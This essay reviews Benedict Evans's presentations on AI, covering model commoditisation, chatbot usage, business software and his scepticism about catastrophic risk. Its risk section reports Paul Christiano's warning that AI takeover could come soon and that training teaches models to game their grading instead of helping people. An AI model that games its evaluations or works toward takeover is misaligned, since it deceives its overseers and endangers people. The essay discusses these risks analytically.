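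His other image was "infinite interns". An intern can listen to a call and tell whether the customer is angry, but no company could afford to have interns listen to every call. A car seat supplier had put a neural network on a cheap chip with a phone camera's sensor to spot wrinkles in the fabric. Three engineers at Instacart, a grocery delivery company in which a16z had invested, improved the routing of shoppers through stores by 50 percent.

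Evans called it the most common misconception that machine learning was "a single, general purpose thing", and he expected each problem to need its own data and often its own company. That expectation has not held for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many products now run, since the same model can draft a contract, write a program and describe a photograph. Evans partly conceded this in early 2024, in an interview that the marketing magazine Contagious (2024) published as *AI will just be software...unless it kills us all*. He said it was not clear that AI would end up looking like databases, "because the whole point is massive scale". But he still argued that no single company would win everything, and he makes that argument again in his work on LLMs.

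By October 2019 Evans thought machine learning was becoming an unnoticed part of ordinary products. In *The deployment phase of machine learning* he gave the example of a phone that extracts the text from a photo. He wrote that this is AI, "but it's also just text".

### The decks since ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and two weeks later Evans asked it for his own biography. It wrongly described him as still working at Andreessen Horowitz and as having worked at Bain, founded a company and written some books. In *ChatGPT and the Imagenet moment*, Evans (2022) explained that such a model produces text that fits the pattern of a biography without drawing on a store of facts.

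AI was still one of several subjects in the February 2023 version of *The New Gatekeepers*, a deck his site files under 2022. Generative machine learning came third, after the end of low interest rates and changes in commerce. Ten months later, AI came first in the title of *AI and Everything Else* (Evans, 2023). Part of that deck explains that an LLM responds to a question by working out what an answer would probably look like. It is not a database, and its answers are not predictable. Evans still followed other subjects. He told Contagious that while everyone discussed AI, the carmaker BYD had started to outsell Tesla and most of the economy was still absorbing ideas from 1995 and 2000.

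Evans organized the first of the four editions of *AI Eats the World*, from November 2024, around how far the models would scale, how they were useful and how companies would deploy them. Labs had been getting better results by using more data and computing power. If those gains slowed, Evans thought, LLMs would be just more software. If they continued, LLMs might do "everything", and companies would need far fewer other programs. He still ended with a long section on e-commerce, television and cars.

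Evans made an entirely new deck six months later. In May 2025, Evans (2025) added a large question mark to his chart of platform shifts, which ran from mainframes to generative AI, because the change "could be a lot bigger" if the models kept improving. He explained the question mark that November in the autumn edition of *AI Eats the World*. With PCs, the web and smartphones, people knew the physical limits of what could happen the following year, but with LLMs, "we don't know how much better this could get".

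Evans also devoted more of each successive deck to money. He put the capital spending of Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon's cloud business at about $220 billion for 2024, less than his figure of roughly $300 billion for all the world's telecoms companies. His figure for the four in 2025 was about $400 billion, and by May 2026 they were planning to spend $700 billion that year. OpenAI, which had no comparable profits to spend, had announced commitments of $1.4 trillion. Evans described some of the financing as circular, because OpenAI was buying Nvidia's chips with Nvidia's money.

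In the May 2026 edition of *AI Eats the World*, Evans offered what he called "a provisional thesis". He argued that models are commodities, that a chat window is a poor way to use them for most purposes, and that the labs cannot build every application themselves. He concluded that the models will become infrastructure and that new ideas will come from companies that build on top of them. In November, after four editions, he dropped the title and called his new deck "AI Questions".

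### Models as commodities

The thesis rests on a comparison between mobile networks in 2010 and LLMs in 2026. Mobile operators sold bits, and AI labs sell tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In both cases, each extra unit costs the seller money, demand has exceeded capacity, and customers struggle to relate the price to what they get. Mobile pricing settled into flat monthly bundles with a data cap, while wifi carried some of the traffic. Models that run on people's own devices might similarly reduce the load on the labs.

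While capacity is short, an AI lab can charge according to what its customer gains. Evans doubts this will last once supply catches up, because mobile operators kept little of the value their networks made possible.

As further evidence, he says that models lack network effects, which make a product better for each user as more people join. He made a similar point about databases in 2018. He also says that the models get similar scores. In 2024 he plotted quality against price and found that a buyer could have the best model, or one "90% as good at 5% of the price". A year later he showed the leading labs close together on two general tests, LMArena and MMLU-Pro.

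Evans calls many of these tests saturated, which weakens the second piece of evidence. When every model scores near the top, a test cannot separate good models from better ones. The Remote Labor Index does separate them because its work is harder. It measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (2026) reported a score of 41.3 percent for its own Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a difference that a customer with a difficult project would notice.

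The lead may not last long. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra soon afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #195*, a weekly newsletter on AI, that Astra matched Fable on one combined index of benchmarks and trailed it by three points on another. According to Evans, a lab has to build its next frontier model every six to nine months. A lab may therefore be able to charge more for the best model but still earn little if it spends the extra revenue on staying ahead.

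The blogger Philipp Dubach thinks Evans's material supports the view that AI models are commodities more clearly than Evans admits. In *Is AI Really Eating the World?*, Dubach finds more durable advantages in unique data, customer relationships and distribution. Evans is close to this view. He noted in 2025 that the models might be near-commodities but that "market position is not, so far", since many more people used ChatGPT than its rivals.

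### How often people use chatbots

ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users by May 2026, according to OpenAI's figures in Evans's presentation, and about 5 percent of them paid. Those 45 million or so subscribers make it a large business by most standards, but Evans is more interested in the 95 percent who don't pay, and in why OpenAI reports weekly rather than daily users.

His best data come from summaries that OpenAI sent to users at the end of 2025, showing each user's message count and rank. Evans collected figures that users reported and concluded that at least 80 percent of users had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in the year, or under three a day. He called consumer use "a mile wide and an inch deep". The annual totals slightly understate use, because people who joined in the autumn had only a few months to send messages. Message counts are also a crude measure of value, since one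 message can ask for a list of baby names or for a week's programming. But surveys in several of his decks show a similar pattern, with many more weekly users than daily ones.

Evans explains the gap with VisiCalc, the first software spreadsheet. It cut 20 hours of work to 15 minutes for some people, and an accountant who saw it could start using it at once. A lawyer would have found it clever but had no use for it. Programmers today are like those accountants because they have an immediate use for AI. Everyone else has to notice which parts of their work a chatbot could do, and most people do not spend their day looking for ways to reorganize their work. Evans thinks that either they will learn in time or somebody will have to build the model into a product that shows them what to use it for.

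Companies have also been slow to adopt LLMs. In the surveys of chief information officers that he used in 2024 and 2025, about a quarter had put an LLM project into regular use, with little change between the two. Cloud computing, which he calls old and boring, still runs only about 30 percent of large companies' work.

Even so, in the same May 2026 deck Evans described the revenue growth of OpenAI and Anthropic as unprecedented, with demand far ahead of supply, and coding was by far the largest category of business spending on AI. A small number of people who use a model all day can matter more to its maker than hundreds of millions who use it about once a week.

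### Business software

By February 2026, the worry that companies might stop buying software if a model could write a program in minutes was well established. That month, Stratechery introduced its interview with Evans as partly about "the crisis facing software". Evans replied briefly in his May deck that "Writing code isn't the hard part", and in full in September in *AI, tools and transformation* (Evans, 2026).

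He wrote that a big American company already has hundreds of pieces of software and is still full of boring, repetitive tasks. People in Silicon Valley like building tools, so they assume that everyone will build one when it becomes easy. But a very good divorce lawyer thinks about clients and cases all day. She may never notice that software could do part of her work, and even if she does, the right tool may be far from obvious. Many successful software companies came after half a dozen others had tried to solve the same problem and got it slightly wrong.

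Then everyone else has to use the new process. A new way to pay suppliers may affect 500 people in five departments, under four sets of regulations. One employee with a good idea cannot make that change alone. It requires a decision, a purchase and perhaps an 18-month sales process.

Evans places software on a range from improvised to institutionalized. The accounting firm PwC hires 3,000 to 4,000 graduates a year and needs a dedicated system, while a firm that hires five can manage with email and a shared folder. When an improvised method starts to involve significant money and risk, the company needs security, audits and someone accountable for it. He describes Carta as a $4 billion company that manages one spreadsheet for the chief financial officer.

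Evans's point about institutions is persuasive, because cheap code does not shorten an argument between five departments. He is less convincing when he treats noticing problems as work for people. He describes engineers who walk around a law firm and see what the lawyers have missed, but this takes observation and reasoning, and he gives no reason why a model with access to the firm's email and files could not learn to do it.

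### Catastrophic risk

Evans set out his view of AGI most fully in *Ways to think about AGI* in May 2024. Some serious scientists thought AGI might be close, and others disagreed. Evans argued that neither group could know, because nobody has a theory of what general intelligence is or of why LLMs work so well. In his view, surveying the experts does not help, since an average of many guesses is still a guess.

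He compared the situation with the Apollo program, whose engineers had a theory of gravity and knew how far away the moon was. Isaac Newton could have checked their calculations. In Evans's analogy, people building LLMs keep making larger rockets and can see them going higher, but don't know how far they have to go. "Will they get there? Maybe, yes!" he said. He admitted that the comparison is flawed because a failed moon landing could not have ended humanity.

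He thought some warnings came from companies that wanted to keep out competitors, though plenty were sincere. If the people he calls "doomers" were right, he saw little that anyone could do. The methods were public, chips would spread and models would get more efficient, so what they feared would happen anyway over a few decades: "you can't ban mathematics". He concluded that, by default, AI would become more software and more automation, with some pain and scandals along the way. He added that this was the answer he preferred.

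His tone had been lighter when he spoke to Contagious a few months earlier. He said the AGI debate reminded him of crypto, with "a lot of very cultish people talking to each other". In ten years, he said, it would all be software, "unless, of course, it goes to AGI and kills us all". He compared passing a law on AI to passing a law on spreadsheets.

Evans is right that nobody knows how long the wait will be, but this supports a short wait as much as a long one. He still calls "more software" the default outcome, and his only support is that earlier waves of AI ended that way. His argument against control also works on a scale of decades. His own charts suggest that control may be feasible in the next few years, because four companies account for $700 billion of planned spending and a government could identify them.

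He has said less about catastrophe since. Neither the November 2025 deck nor the May 2026 one has a slide on it, though he ended the second with the advice to "presume radical uncertainty". On the podcast of Farnam Street, a site about decision-making, he said that "in 10 years' time, it'll just be software". In 2026 Lenny's Newsletter, which covers product management, summarized part of a conversation with him as "why things will probably be okay", in a list where the other items were about jobs, companies and the backlash against AI.

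Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for actually helping people, so they learn to game the grading. This concern does not depend on a theory of general intelligence, and researchers can look for the behavior in existing models. Evans's 2024 reply that the experts are guessing therefore applies to only part of Christiano's argument, the three-year estimate, which is a judgment. Mowshowitz, who takes the danger very seriously, wrote that same month that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year but "also might not".

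### Earlier platform shifts as a guide

Evans's comparison of AI with PCs, the web and smartphones is most useful for the patterns he drew from those earlier technologies. Early leaders often lost, companies first used each technology for their old tasks, and the best uses took years to find. Nothing about AI so far contradicts this, except perhaps the speed of its adoption, which he attributed to ChatGPT being a website that people could try without buying a new device.

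The comparison with smartphones is a poor guide to what the models will be able to do. Phones improved quickly too, but people in 2007 didn't have to wonder whether the next one would do their jobs. In November 2024, Evans suggested that LLMs were useful for synthesis and summary, and wrote "Not yet" beside reasoning. Two years later, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) initially found that the best agent could complete 2.5 percent of its projects. Thirteen months later, Fable 5.2 completed 41.3 percent.

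The S-curve will not settle the question either, because scores on the index must flatten as they approach 100 percent, whether or not the models keep improving. A flat line would show that scores had reached the test's limit. Smartphone sales similarly had to slow once most adults owned one.

Evans replies that a model can be capable without people adopting it. OpenAI talks about a "capability gap" between what its models can do and what people do with them. In a passage Willison quoted in 2026, Evans called this a way to avoid admitting that the company does not have "clear product-market fit", a product that enough people clearly want. His argument is good for chatbots but weaker for agents that can finish a freelance project, because the client has already thought of the task and set aside money for it. Even so, Fable 5.2 fell short on more than half of the projects, and a client who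 has to check everything may prefer to hire a person.

Christiano's warning is harder to answer this way, because an AI system could become dangerous inside a single company that built it and uses it all day, even if everyone else rarely uses chatbots.
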